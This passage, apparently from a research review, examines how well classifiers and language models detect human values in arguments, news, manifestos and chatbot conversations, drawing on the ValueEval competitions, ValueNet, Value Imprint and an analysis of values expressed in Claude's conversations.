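If the classifier labels one more sentence, which has a probability *p* of expressing the value, this adds on average 2*p* to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. F1 therefore rises if *p* is more than half the current F1. For a classifier with an F1 of 0.34 and accurate probabilities, the best threshold is about 0.17. At that threshold, the classifier labels many sentences that probably don't express the value, which maximises F1 but distorts counts.

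Tuning thresholds can also lower scores for rare categories. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026), Yeste and Rosso predicted broad groups of values, such as openness to change and conservation. Tuning lowered the average score for those two from 0.42 to 0.38, probably because openness was too rare in the validation data to choose a reliable threshold. In their abstract, they attribute a rise from 0.41 to 0.57 for another pair, social and personal focus, to tuning, but tuning the basic model raised that score only to 0.43. The models that reached 0.57 also had extra inputs, such as word lists for emotions.

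### The two ValueEval competitions

Many ideas for improving value classifiers come from two shared tasks, competitions in which teams train on the same data and organisers score their predictions on hidden labels. Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 4*, describe the first, in which 39 teams classified short arguments into 20 value categories. The winning team, Adam Smith, scored 0.56, compared with 0.42 for the organisers' BERT model. (Teams competed under the names of ethicists.)

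The 2024 competition used sentences from the ValuesML news articles and manifestos. Touché (2024) lists the team Hierocles of Alexandria first, with a macro-F1 of 0.39, and the runner-up at 0.35. Both teams worked with the original nine languages. The best score on the English translations was 0.28.

The fall from 0.56 in 2023 to 0.39 in 2024 doesn't mean that classifiers got worse, because the data and the scoring method both changed. Around nine in ten of the arguments in the main 2023 data have at least two value categories, so answering "yes" for every category scored 0.26. About half of the 2024 sentences have no value at all, and random guessing scored only 0.06. The 2023 organisers also averaged precision and recall over the categories before combining them, which gives higher figures than the plain average of F1 scores. By the plain average, the 2023 winner scored 0.55 and BERT scored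 0.39.

Translation probably loses some information, but it may not explain the whole gap between 0.39 and 0.28. Each language had its own annotation team, and some teams found values far more often than others. About 30 per cent of the French and English sentences have a value label, compared with 86 per cent of the Hebrew ones. A model that receives the original text can learn that Hebrew sentences usually have a label, but translation removes most of the evidence that a sentence was in Hebrew. The winning system also classified sequences of sentences and treated each language separately, so it had other advantages besides the original wording.

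Scores also fell when the kind of text changed. Adam Smith's system dropped from 0.56 on the main 2023 arguments to 0.40 on arguments from the Nahj al-Balagha and 0.27 on those from the *New York Times*. Labels are sparser in the latter two sets, which alone lowers F1. Always answering "yes" scored 0.13 and 0.15 on them, respectively. Even so, a score on one kind of text is a poor predictor of performance on another, and neither competition included conversations.

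### Adding definitions

An ordinary classifier represents each value only as a numbered output and has to learn its meaning from the examples. Fang, Fang and Nguyen (2023), in *Epicurus at SemEval-2023 Task 4*, instead described each value with statements such as "It is important to have a good time", which they adapted from annotation instructions and survey questions. They paired each argument's premise with every statement and trained BERT to predict whether the statement followed from the premise. To get one answer per value, they averaged the predictions for that value's statements and applied a threshold.

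The best version scored a macro-F1 of 0.450, compared with 0.391 for the organisers' BERT model (0.46 and 0.42 by the official calculation). Part of this gain comes from class weights, since the same system scored 0.431 without them. The tuned threshold may also have helped.

Pairing every premise with every statement takes a lot of computation, and one model took about 20 hours to train on a graphics processor. In a later test, using only two randomly chosen statements per value raised the score slightly, to 0.458, and cut computation by about 90 per cent. A few good definitions therefore seem to be enough.

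Yeste and Rosso added definitions differently in their study of context. They wrote 58 short texts that define the nineteen values or explain how to tell them apart. For each input, a search program picked the two most similar texts and attached them. When the model also had the full document as context, adding these texts raised the macro-F1 of DeBERTa-base from 0.285 to 0.314.

They then trained the same model with two texts picked at random from the 58, and it scored 0.311. So almost none of the gain depended on whether the definitions suited the sentence. Yeste and Rosso conclude that the model benefited from exposure to the definitions in general. That is plausible, but varying the input can itself make a network less likely to memorise its training examples. Attaching random passages about gardening would be a useful test, because if they helped as much, the definitions would not explain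 the gain.

### Adding the surrounding text

In the same study, Yeste and Rosso compared three amounts of context. They marked the sentence to be classified. For the document condition, they added whole sentences on either side of it until the input reached 824 tokens.

| Input | DeBERTa-base | DeBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 0.260 | 0.242 |
| With up to two sentences on either side | 0.280 | 0.207 |
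| With the document | 0.285 | 0.280 |
| With the document and two retrieved texts | 0.314 | 0.294 |

The base model improved with each increase in context. The large model got worse with a few neighbouring sentences but better with the whole document. There is no obvious reason why a little context would hurt the large model when a lot helps, so the drop may reflect unstable training.

In Yeste and Rosso's measurement study, a DeBERTa model that received only the sentence scored 0.317 on the same test sentences, slightly more than the best model in the table. The two studies used different versions of DeBERTa, training settings and thresholds. Context and definitions did improve the model they were added to, but better settings might have achieved the same gains without them.

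In their measurement study, Yeste and Rosso also trained a model that received the two previous sentences and their value labels. These labels came from annotators during training, but on new text they came from the basic model, whose mistakes could cause errors in the second model. With a tuned threshold, none of the extra inputs they tried, including these, changed macro-F1 by more than 0.003.

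That result comes from news and manifestos. The same design might help more in conversations, where a reply often responds to somebody else's turn.

### Giving rare values more influence

Class weights and upsampling are two ways to stop a classifier from neglecting rare values. Upsampling repeats the rare examples in the training data. In *Edward Said at Touché*, Aydin, Shaar and Cardie (2024) quadrupled the examples for fourteen labels on which an earlier model had done badly. This raised RoBERTa-large's score from 0.23 to 0.28, which tied for the best result on the English translations, but DeBERTa-large stayed at 0.26.

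RoBERTa's gain from upsampling may be partly luck. Without upsampling, RoBERTa-large scored below the organisers' smaller BERT model, at 0.24, which suggests its training went poorly. Aydin and colleagues used a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices during training, so the variation in scores between runs is unknown.

Aydin and colleagues used a loss function that targeted F1 directly. F1 changes abruptly when an answer flips between yes and no, so such losses usually replace the yes-or-no answers with probabilities, which change smoothly. They partly credit this loss for beating the baseline. But all four of their models used it, and the BERT baseline was a different, smaller network, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the loss and how much from the network.

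Fang and colleagues got mixed results from class weights. Weighting raised the score from 0.431 to 0.450 with definitions from the annotation instructions, but only from 0.434 to 0.435 with definitions from surveys. It lowered both scores on the religious texts. The weights were the same for every value and gave more influence to the rarer of the two possible answers, which was usually that a statement follows from the premise. This probably made the models answer "yes" more often, which is riskier on texts with fewer labels.

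*Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested an asymmetric loss, which gives less weight to absent values that the model already classifies well. Over five runs, it averaged 0.283, compared with 0.293 for ordinary binary cross-entropy, and its scores varied about five times as much. Of these methods, choosing a better threshold seems the safest first step because it takes almost no compute and leaves the network unchanged.

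### Checking first whether any value is present

Half of the ValuesML sentences express no value, so it seems sensible to filter them out first. One classifier detects whether a sentence expresses any value, and a second labels the value in those that do. Yeste and Rosso's team used such a two-stage system in the 2024 competition and tied for the best English score.

Their later experiments suggest that the first stage wasn't the reason. In the higher-order values study, Yeste and Rosso tested the filter on four pairs of broad value groups. On the whole test set, the score for one pair, growth and self-protection, was 0.58 with or without the filter, and the scores for the other three pairs changed by at most 0.01. The growth and self-protection score did rise from 0.58 to 0.77 on validation data, but they calculated the higher figure only on sentences that passed the filter, which had removed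 many sentences where a false positive was possible.

The filter can remove false positives, but the second classifier cannot recover a sentence the filter wrongly rejected. If the filter passes 80 per cent of the sentences that express a value, and the second classifier finds half of those, the system finds only 40 per cent of them overall.

Yeste and Rosso also tried a filter based on Schwartz's groups. For example, the system could answer "benevolence" only if it had already detected self-transcendence. The filter was not significantly better than direct prediction in any of the eight groups, and it was significantly worse in several. A gentler design could lower the probability of benevolence without ruling it out, but they didn't test one.

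### Respecting Schwartz's circle

*Beyond Independent Labels* uses the circle more gently. After training, a program called a decoder chooses the set of values with the highest total score:

total = sum of margins + a small reward for each neighbouring pair − 0.2 for each opposing pair

A value's margin is how far its probability is above its threshold, measured in log-odds: ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*)), where *p* is the probability and *t* is the threshold. Suppose the classifier gives power a high probability and gives universalism, on the opposite side of the circle, a probability of 0.22 with a threshold of 0.20. Universalism's margin is 0.12, less than the penalty of 0.2, so the decoder drops it. With a probability of 0.25, the margin would be 0.29 and the decoder would keep it.

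The decoder treats two values as opposed if they are at least eight steps apart on the circle of nineteen values. Hedonism and tradition are seven steps apart, so sentences about enjoying a festival, which can express both, avoid the penalty for opposed values.

Yeste and Rosso found that the decoder changed the labels of about 2.5 per cent of sentences. Macro-F1 rose from 0.2934 to 0.2943, a difference that could easily be chance. The predicted sets fit Schwartz's theory slightly better, and a decoder with the values in random order produced almost no such improvement. This is weak evidence that the theory helps, because the measure of fit uses the same circle as the decoder. A decoder that discourages opposing values should produce fewer of them even if its labels are no more accurate.

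Building Schwartz's circle of values into the training loss helped even less. Penalising the classifier for assigning probability to values far from the correct ones on the circle gave a macro-F1 of 0.296 with Schwartz's order and 0.295 with a random order. Another version, which treated neighbours of the correct value as partly correct, reduced macro-F1 to 0.165.

### Larger models and ensembles

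Larger networks don't reliably classify values better. In *Aristoxenus at SemEval-2023 Task 4*, Zaikis, Stefanidis and colleagues (2023) found that RoBERTa-base scored 0.60 on the 2023 validation data and RoBERTa-large scored 0.48. When they trained both networks to predict whether a premise supports or opposes its conclusion before training them on values, the scores rose to 0.62 and 0.58. The large model gained more but still scored lower. A large network has more weights to adjust with the same few thousand examples, which may make its training less stable.

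There are exceptions. The runner-up in 2023, John Arthur, used a very large version of DeBERTa and scored 0.55 with a single network. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and got results comparable to the winning system's.

Zaikis and colleagues also trained two separate models for each value, forty in all, and combined their predictions by majority vote. They report that this worked much better than their single multi-label model. But their official score was 0.47, well below that of John Arthur's single multi-label model, so separate models aren't necessary for a good result.

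Combining several models, known as ensembling, works more consistently. Models trained with different settings or random seeds make partly different mistakes, and averaging their probabilities cancels some of these. Adam Smith's winning system averaged twelve models, half RoBERTa and half DeBERTa. Within each half, the team aimed for a low loss in some models and a high F1 in others. In a later test, just three of the DeBERTa models scored slightly higher than all twelve together.

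In Yeste and Rosso's measurement study, most of the gain from combining models came from averaging rather than from extra inputs. With a tuned threshold, one DeBERTa model scored 0.317, and averaging three training runs raised the score to 0.331. Replacing two of the runs with models that had extra inputs, one with word-category scores and the other with the two previous sentences, raised it to 0.335.

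With separate thresholds for each value, the same ensemble scored 0.338, apparently the highest macro-F1 so far on the English version of ValuesML, up from 0.28 in 2024. Nearly all of the improvement comes from choosing better thresholds, because the ensemble scored only 0.284 at the competition's default threshold of 0.5. For the original languages, the best score is still the 0.39 from 2024, and for the 2023 arguments it is about 0.56. Only Value Imprint's result, an accuracy of 80 per cent, comes from conversations, and it can't be compared with the others because each exchange has exactly one of seven broad labels.

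## Which values are hardest to classify, and why

A classifier's overall score hides large differences between values. The winning system in the 2023 ValueEval competition had an F1 of 0.56 across all categories, but 0.84 for protecting nature and only 0.19 for humility. Obi and colleagues and Aydin and colleagues both link low scores to rarity, which explains part of the difference. But values with about the same number of training examples can still get very different scores, so rarity can't be the only cause.

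### Scores by value

Qiu and colleagues report BERT's accuracy on three versions of ValueNet's one-sentence situations: the original data, a "balanced" version with fewer benevolence items, and an "augmented" version that restores low-agreement items and labels them "unrelated".

| Value | Original | Balanced | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Benevolence | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
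| Hedonism | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Tradition | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Stimulation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Achievement | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Security | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Universalism | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Self-direction | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Power | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so BERT learned almost nothing useful about power.

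Value Imprint's scores come from exchanges with a chatbot.

| Category | Exchanges labelled by hand | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice/human and animal rights | 203 | 0.883 |
| Information seeking | 2,403 | 0.831 |
| Wisdom/knowledge | 1,999 | 0.815 |
| Duty/accountability | 619 | 0.813 |
| Civility/tolerance | 495 | 0.808 |
| Well-being/peace | 386 | 0.649 |
| Empathy/helpfulness | 396 | 0.629 |

The next table covers the two ValueEval competitions. For 2023, which used short arguments, it gives the winner's scores from Kiesel and colleagues. For 2024, which used sentences from news and manifestos, it gives the lowest and highest scores of five models that worked on the English translations. Four of these models are from Aydin and colleagues, and the fifth is the organisers' BERT model.

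| Value | Share of arguments, 2023 | F1, 2023 | Share of sentences, 2024 | F1, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism: nature | 9% | 0.84 | 2.2% | 0.55–0.58 |
| Security: personal | 34% | 0.79 | 2.1% | 0.16–0.32 |
| Universalism: concern | 37% | 0.74 | 4.9% | 0.36–0.42 |
| Self-direction: action | 25% | 0.71 | 3.5% | 0.12–0.17 |
| Security: societal | 25% | 0.67 | 8.6% | 0.40–0.44 |
| Achievement | 26% | 0.66 | 6.4% | 0.25–0.38 |
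| Tradition | 10% | 0.65 | 1.4% | 0.39–0.52 |
| Conformity: rules | 18% | 0.61 | 6.2% | 0.42–0.46 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 4% | 0.61 | 1.4% | 0.00–0.06 |
| Benevolence: caring | 21% | 0.60 | 2.3% | 0.09–0.18 |
| Self-direction: thought | 9% | 0.59 | 1.2% | 0.00–0.05 |
| Universalism: objectivity | 30% | 0.53 | not used | not used |
| Power: resources | 6% | 0.52 | 5.1% | 0.18–0.35 |
| Power: dominance | 7% | 0.48 | 4.5% | 0.12–0.31 |
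| Universalism: tolerance | 12% | 0.41 | 1.0% | 0.02–0.27 |
| Benevolence: dependability | 10% | 0.36 | 2.0% | 0.04–0.23 |
| Face | 6% | 0.30 | 1.8% | 0.07–0.21 |
| Hedonism | 2% | 0.29 | 0.8% | 0.09–0.26 |
| Stimulation | 5% | 0.22 | 2.6% | 0.04–0.26 |
| Humility | 5% | 0.19 | 0.2% | 0.00–0.07 |

The 2023 shares are calculated from the F1 scores of a baseline that always predicts "yes". For a value with share *s*, this baseline has a recall of 1 and a precision of *s*, so F1 = 2*s*/(1 + *s*) and *s* = F1/(2 − F1). The 2024 shares come from Yeste and Rosso and cover the whole corpus.

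In the 2023 test set, 1,266 of the 1,576 arguments are about just ten topics, so a value's 2023 score in this table depends a lot on which topics happened to be included. The 2024 models are no longer the best available, and the lower thresholds that Yeste and Rosso later used probably helped the values that had scored zero.

### How much rarity explains

Common values tend to score higher. The rank correlation between a value's share and its F1 is 0.66 for the 2023 winner and 0.62 for the average of the five 2024 models.

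Rare values get lower F1 scores partly because of how F1 is calculated, and this would happen even if a classifier had learned every value equally well. Suppose it finds 60 per cent of the arguments that express a value and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Its F1 would be 0.71 for a value that appears in 37 per cent of arguments, but 0.47 for one that appears in 5 per cent, because wrong flags would outnumber correct ones.

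The same thing seems to have happened when the 2023 winner was tested on the Nahj al-Balagha. Face is about twice as common there, at 13 per cent, and the F1 for face rose from 0.30 to 0.58, although the model had not been trained on any such texts. The share of universalism: concern fell from 37 to 6 per cent, and its F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.26. The unfamiliar style may account for some of that drop, but it can't explain why face improved.

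Rarity alone does not explain which values are hard to classify, because equally rare values can get very different scores. In the 2023 test set, nature, tradition, self-direction: thought and dependability each appear in 9 or 10 per cent of arguments, but their scores are 0.84, 0.65, 0.59 and 0.36 respectively. In 2024, tradition and interpersonal conformity each had about 600 training sentences, if the training data had the same mix of values as the whole corpus. Every model scored at least 0.39 on tradition, but none scored above 0.06 on interpersonal conformity. Achievement had about three times as many training sentences as nature, but all five models did better on nature.

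When Qiu and colleagues removed some of the benevolence items to make a balanced version of ValueNet, accuracy on benevolence fell from 0.68 to 0.58. They attribute the drop to the smaller sample, which would suggest that rarer values are harder to classify, but the mix of labels also changed. They removed only "no" and "unrelated" items, so a larger share of the remaining benevolence items were "yes", which BERT found hardest. On the original data, BERT got 74 per cent of the "no" items right, 55 per cent of the "unrelated" ones and 39 per cent of the "yes" ones.

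If half of the benevolence items were "no" and the rest were evenly split, BERT would score 0.61 at those rates. Removing half of the "no" and "unrelated" items from the test set would lower its score to 0.56, even though the model would be no worse. Accuracy also changed for values whose items stayed the same, falling five points for stimulation and rising six for power. The ten-point fall is probably too large to come only from the new mix of items, but it is weaker evidence that rarity is the cause than it first appears.

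Aydin and colleagues tested the effect of rarity differently, by repeating the training examples of some low-scoring values (upsampling). Without upsampling, their two models and the BERT baseline all scored zero on self-direction (thought), interpersonal conformity and humility, while random guessing scored 0.02 and 0.03 on the first two. With upsampling, scores on the three values rose to between 0.03 and 0.07. The zeros may mean only that the predicted probabilities for these rare values never reached the threshold for assigning a label. Repeating examples can raise those probabilities without teaching the model anything about the value.

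Scores for tolerance improved more, from 0.06 to 0.27 in RoBERTa and from 0.11 to 0.19 in DeBERTa. But DeBERTa's score for stimulation rose from 0.07 to 0.26 even though Aydin and colleagues hadn't copied any stimulation examples, so changes of this size could be due to chance. Copies also contain no new wording, so the experiment can't show how much new examples would help.

New training examples seem to help overall. The team John Arthur, which placed second in 2023, raised its macro-F1 from 0.53 to 0.55 by adding 100 arguments from the Chinese website Zhihu to its training data. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report that BERT's score rose from 0.33 to 0.42 when they enlarged the dataset, though the test set also changed. Neither result shows that the rare values improved the most.

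### The justice score in Value Imprint

Obi and colleagues say their classifier struggled with empathy and well-being because those categories were "significantly underrepresented". But justice, with only about half as many examples as either, got the highest score.

That score comes from a small sample. Obi and colleagues kept 20 per cent of the exchanges for testing, which would include about 41 labelled as justice. The classifier would get an F1 of 0.883 if it found 34 of them, missed 7 and wrongly labelled 2 others as justice. The annotators, the classifier or both would then have chosen justice for 43 exchanges, agreeing on 34. Treating those 43 as a random sample gives a 95 per cent interval for F1 of roughly 0.79 to 0.94.

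The same calculation gives about 0.56 to 0.73 for well-being and 0.54 to 0.71 for empathy, assuming the classifier made as many false alarms as misses. So justice really was easier for this classifier than those two categories. Its lead over information seeking, which scored 0.831, could easily be chance.

The class weights may have made up for the shortage of justice examples. But they also favoured empathy and well-being, so the low scores for those two values need another explanation.

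The published examples suggest one explanation. The two justice exchanges are about buying a slave and hitting a dog, and few requests in the other categories would resemble either. Empathy and well-being are much closer to each other, and the request for help with anxiety could have been labeled as either. When each text gets only one label, each mix-up counts twice, as a miss for one category and a false alarm for the other. If this explanation is right, a confusion matrix (a table of true labels against predicted ones) should show many of the misclassified empathy exchanges under well-being, and many of the misclassified well-being exchanges under empathy.

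### Blurred boundaries between values

If classifiers struggle mainly to tell similar values apart, most wrong labels should be close to the right ones on Schwartz's circle. Yeste and Rosso's study of the circle lets readers check this for news and manifestos. Their basic classifier used a threshold tuned for each value, and the published totals imply that about seven in ten of the labels it assigned were wrong.

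Only 19 per cent of the wrong labels were within two steps of a value the annotators had chosen. Random errors would give about 22 per cent, because four of the eighteen other values are that close to any given value. By this measure, the classifier confused neighbouring values no more often than chance.

That comparison is probably unfair, because many wrong labels must have fallen on sentences to which the annotators gave no value, so there was no correct value for them to be near. Yeste and Rosso report that 51 per cent of the wrong labels were on the far side of the circle from every correct value, compared with 22 per cent expected by chance, most likely because wrong labels on sentences without a value automatically count as "far side". If so, and if far-side errors otherwise occurred at the chance rate, about 37 per cent of the wrong labels were on sentences without a value. Of the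 rest, about 30 per cent were near a correct value, which is somewhat more than chance. Confusion between neighbouring values therefore seems real but accounts for a minority of the errors.

In one of Yeste and Rosso's examples of these confusions, a sentence calls on allied countries to stay united in increasing sanctions. The annotators labelled it "power: resources", but the classifier predicted "power: dominance". Another sentence says that the countries of a region should eventually join the European Union, subject to conditions. The annotators chose interpersonal conformity, while the classifier predicted two values, conformity to rules and self-direction of action. Conformity to rules seems at least as good a label as the annotators' choice, since meeting the conditions for membership has more to do with rules than with not upsetting people. Yeste and Rosso picked these sentences because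 their decoder improved the labels, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

If blurred boundaries are the main cause of the difficulty, merging similar values should remove most of it. Yeste and Rosso tried this by dividing the circle into two halves, growth and self-protection. Their classifier scored 0.58, compared with about 0.32 for a single model on nineteen values, but each half is so common that always answering "yes" would score roughly 0.44. Even with two categories, the classifier was far from reliable, probably because it still had to decide whether a sentence expressed any value at all.

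Blurred boundaries between values are an even less plausible explanation for ValueNet's results. BERT's input already named the value, so the model didn't have to choose between power and achievement. It could still have been hard to tell whether a situation about a promotion was related to power, but BERT also had to classify whether the situation served or harmed that value.

### Values that the text implies without naming

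Speakers often name nature or religion when they appeal to them, but they are less likely to use the word "humble" when they express humility. A direct test of whether this affects classification would compare a classifier's scores for the same value on texts that name it and texts that only imply it.

The 2023 results allow a rougher test. The team Joseph Fletcher used logistic regression, which adds up evidence from separate features of a text. It is much simpler than a transformer and, if the features are words, relies heavily on a few telltale ones. Among the four values that each appear in 9 or 10 per cent of arguments, the model scored highest on nature (0.65), followed by tradition (0.46), self-direction: thought (0.43) and dependability (0.13). The winning transformers' scores followed the same order.

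Nature seems easy to classify largely because it has distinctive vocabulary. Dependability probably has fewer words of its own, since people can appeal to reliability when they talk about almost anything. For power: dominance, the simple model scored only 0.05 and the winner scored 0.48, so the transformers must have used more than obvious words.

Interpersonal conformity fits this explanation too. The simple model scored 0.44 on it in the 2023 arguments, although only about 57 of the test arguments express it. The test set covers few topics, so many of those arguments may share the same wording. Politeness is harder to spot in a news report, where it may take the form of one government trying not to offend another. Even in 2023, though, the ten best teams' scores on interpersonal conformity ranged from 0.29 to 0.69, while their scores on nature ranged only from 0.72 to 0.86.

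Current methods may be unable to infer some of the value labels on the arguments. The top five teams all missed the same 26 per cent of the labels in the main test set. Readers may need background knowledge to infer these values, or the annotators could have labelled them wrongly. Reading a hundred of these cases would be a quick way to find out which is more common.

### Scores that are easier to get than they look

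BERT's accuracy of 0.82 on conformity is by far the highest in ValueNet, which may be partly because most conformity items have the same answer. If four fifths of them did, a model could score 0.80 by always giving that answer. BERT could learn to do this for conformity specifically because its input included the name of the value. Its accuracy on conformity also stayed within a point across the three versions of the data, as one would expect if it relied on the most common answer.

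The mix of answers alone can't explain BERT's accuracy on conformity or power. If BERT had recognized each answer as reliably for every value as it did overall, its accuracy on any value would be between 0.39 and 0.74, whatever the mix. Its accuracy was above this range for conformity and below it for power, so it must have been unusually good at recognizing some answers for conformity and unusually bad at recognizing some for power. For conformity, BERT may have learned to recognize the value, or it may just have tended to give the most common answer. Separate F1 scores for "yes", "no" and "unrelated" would distinguish these explanations.

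The result for power is surprising because classifiers can usually identify whether a text presents power as served or harmed. In the direction part of the 2024 competition, which gave the models the correct value, all five scored between 0.77 and 0.82 on both kinds of power and at least 0.68 on every value, including those they almost never detected. On caring, the upsampled RoBERTa scored 0.10 for detection and 0.90 for direction. So in news and manifestos, detecting a value is harder than identifying its direction. ValueNet differs because it includes the answer "unrelated" and because its everyday situations may not show who gains or loses power.

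The score for Universalism: objectivity is also misleading. It is 0.53, about average for the 2023 categories, but the category is so common that always answering "yes" would score 0.46. The winner's lead over that baseline was smaller here than in any other category, and BERT scored only 0.33. Schwartz had left truth-seeking out of his theory because it correlated with values on all sides of the circle, and Kiesel and colleagues suggest that this may be connected to the odd result. That is plausible, since an argument can appeal to facts in support of almost any goal.

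### Disagreement between annotators

Values that people disagree about should be harder to classify, because a classifier can't learn a consistent rule from inconsistent labels. Humility fits this well, since raters of posts on X disagreed about it as much as about any value. But in the Touché23-ValueEval arguments, which don't fit, Homayounirad and colleagues found more disagreement about achievement than about dependability, while the 2023 winner had an F1 of 0.66 on achievement and 0.36 on dependability. Achievement is more common, which could raise both its F1 and the disagreement about it, so disagreement could still make a value harder to classify.

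In ValueNet's augmented version, which includes the items that workers disagreed on, accuracy fell by eight or nine points for universalism, stimulation and achievement. It changed by only two or three points for power and self-direction, the two values with the lowest accuracy in the original data. Disputed items therefore don't seem to be why those two were hard to classify. The relabelling also changed the mix of answers, so the sizes of these changes are only a rough guide.

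A better test would score one annotator's labels as predictions of another's, using F1 for each value. If annotators scored 0.30 against each other on the value "face", a classifier that scored 0.30 would be doing about as well as a person, but if they scored 0.70, the problem would be the classifier.

### Hard in several datasets or only in one

Humility, stimulation, hedonism, face, dependability and tolerance had low scores in both ValueEval competitions. The evidence of general difficulty is strongest for humility, at least for detection, because no system in 2023 scored above 0.39 on it. It is less clear that stimulation and hedonism are hard in general, because BERT did better than average on both in ValueNet, where it didn't have to detect them unprompted.

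Nature, concern for all people, societal security, tradition and conformity to rules were among the easier values to classify in both competitions. Across the nineteen shared values, the rank correlation between the 2023 winner's scores and the average 2024 scores is 0.58, so values that are hard to classify in arguments tend to be hard in news and manifestos too, though not always.

Several values were hard in one kind of text and not in another:

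- Interpersonal conformity and self-direction: thought scored about 0.6 in arguments and almost nothing in news and manifestos.
- Caring also did much worse in news and manifestos, even compared with other values.
- Power had the lowest accuracy in ValueNet but was close to the middle in both competitions.
- Self-direction was hard in ValueNet, and so was self-direction: action in news and manifestos, but action had the fourth-highest score in arguments.

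Empathy and well-being have no exact counterparts outside Value Imprint. The other datasets also do not show whether the values of humility or face would be hard to detect in chats.

Combining all these results into one ranking would be a mistake, because accuracy and F1 can disagree completely and the number of possible answers differs between datasets. For example, a classifier that never detected humility in the 2024 sentences would have an accuracy of 99.76 per cent and an F1 of zero, which would make humility the easiest value by accuracy and the hardest by F1.

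Category names can also mislead. ValueNet has a single score for universalism, 0.51, but the 2023 scores for its four parts range from 0.41 to 0.84. Personal security has the same name in both competitions, but its 2023 definition is broader and includes a comfortable life. This helps explain why it appears in 34 per cent of the 2023 arguments and only 2 per cent of the 2024 sentences.

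## Language models as annotators of conversations

Researchers need labelled examples to train a classifier to recognise a new value, and they have few examples of values such as humility. A large language model such as GPT-4 or Claude can work from written instructions instead. Researchers put a conversation and a description of what to look for into a prompt, and the model writes the labels as text. They don't have to adjust the model's weights, and they can change the list of values by editing the prompt.

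The instructions given to models vary a lot. Koo and colleagues tell the model that it is a psychology assistant specialising in Schwartz's theory. For each value, it writes a sentence about the target person and then gives a score from 1 to 5, or −1 if the conversation has no evidence. Their prompt describes a 1 as "doesn't demonstrate value", which is easy to confuse with having no evidence. Li and colleagues supply definitions of all ten values and, where available, human-labelled examples. *VAL-Bench* (2025), which tests whether chatbots hold consistent beliefs, has no fixed list of values. GPT-4.1 names up to five in its own words, and its instructions distinguish values that a text states from values that the text's phrasing implies.

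*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* splits annotation into two steps. GPT-4.1-mini identifies which of Schwartz's values are present, and GPT-4.1 then classifies whether the text supports or opposes each one. On 240 examples, the models' labels agreed with human labels at a kappa of about 0.62. Two people agreed with each other at 0.75 on which values were present, and at 0.81 when support or opposition was included.

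A prompt can hold a whole conversation, whereas Value Imprint's classifier received only about the first 95 words. The extra context should help with replies like Jerry's, which make little sense alone, but there is little evidence on this. Yeste and Rosso found no consistent benefit from context for prompted models, though they tested news and manifestos, where sentences depend less on what came before.

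### Extracting values from Claude's conversations

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, applied the method to real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They started with 700,000 from one week in February 2025. A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sorted them into four levels by how much subjective judgement they required. "Do I need a visa for Japan?" belongs to the lowest level and "Should I become a vegetarian?" to the highest. The team kept the 308,210 conversations (44 per cent) in the top two levels.

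A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then processed each conversation with several prompts. The prompt for the assistant's values covered those that Claude endorsed, introduced, or implied by how it framed or redirected a request. The prompt for the user's values covered only what the user directly said about their beliefs, preferences or intentions. Neither prompt listed any values. The model wrote two or three sentences of reasoning, then labels of one to four words each. To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations, and the system discarded labels that came from only one or a few of them.

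This produced 3,307 labels for AI values and 2,483 for human values, but some labels mean nearly the same thing. "Technical excellence", "technical competence" and "technical precision" count as three AI values, and "clarity" and "clear communication" count as two human values. A model that worded its labels more consistently could have produced a much shorter list from the same conversations.

To organise the AI values, the team turned each label into a list of numbers, so that labels with similar meanings were close together. The k-means algorithm then grouped nearby labels. A language model proposed broader categories for these groups, removed duplicates and assigned each label to a category. Repeating the process gave 266 clusters, then 26, then 5, and the team edited the names by hand. Practical values made up 31.4 per cent of all mentions, followed by epistemic (22.2), social (21.4),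 protective (13.9) and personal values (11.1). The team chose the number five in advance, so that number isn't a finding about Claude. The large epistemic group is more informative, because it includes values such as "logical coherence" that most lists of human values lack. An annotator restricted to Schwartz's ten values would have missed them.

Six reviewers checked the labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They considered which values they would have named, then judged whether the model's answer covered these and whether its reasoning inferred too much or too little. They approved the answers for AI values in 79 conversations (98.8 per cent) and for user values in 75 (93.8 per cent). Huang and colleagues didn't test whether the reviewers agreed with one another, so these figures aren't comparable with a kappa or an F1. The reviewers also struggled with some cases.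 For example, if Claude writes a prayer at a user's request, the label "religious devotion" fits the prayer, but it is doubtful whether it describes Claude.

### Why users seemed to express so few values

The model found no user values in 54.9 per cent of the conversations and no AI values in only 1.4 per cent. Much of this gap comes from the labelling prompts. In one published example, from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations called WildChat, a user asks for shorter product titles and complains that one is "too long and hard to read". The model labelled the user's values as clarity, conciseness and efficiency. It gave the assistant, which had only supplied the titles, four values, including helpfulness. Huang and colleagues also had a version of the assistant prompt that, like the user prompt, counted only explicit statements. With that version, the model found no assistant values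 in this conversation.

The model found user values in 45.1 per cent of conversations under the explicit-only rule. It found them in 64.3 per cent when another prompt, used to classify whether Claude supported or resisted a user's values, had it consider values that the user "expresses or strongly implies". The gap gives a rough idea of how much the rule matters. If implied values counted for both sides, the model would probably still find values more often for Claude than for users, because almost any useful reply implies helpfulness.

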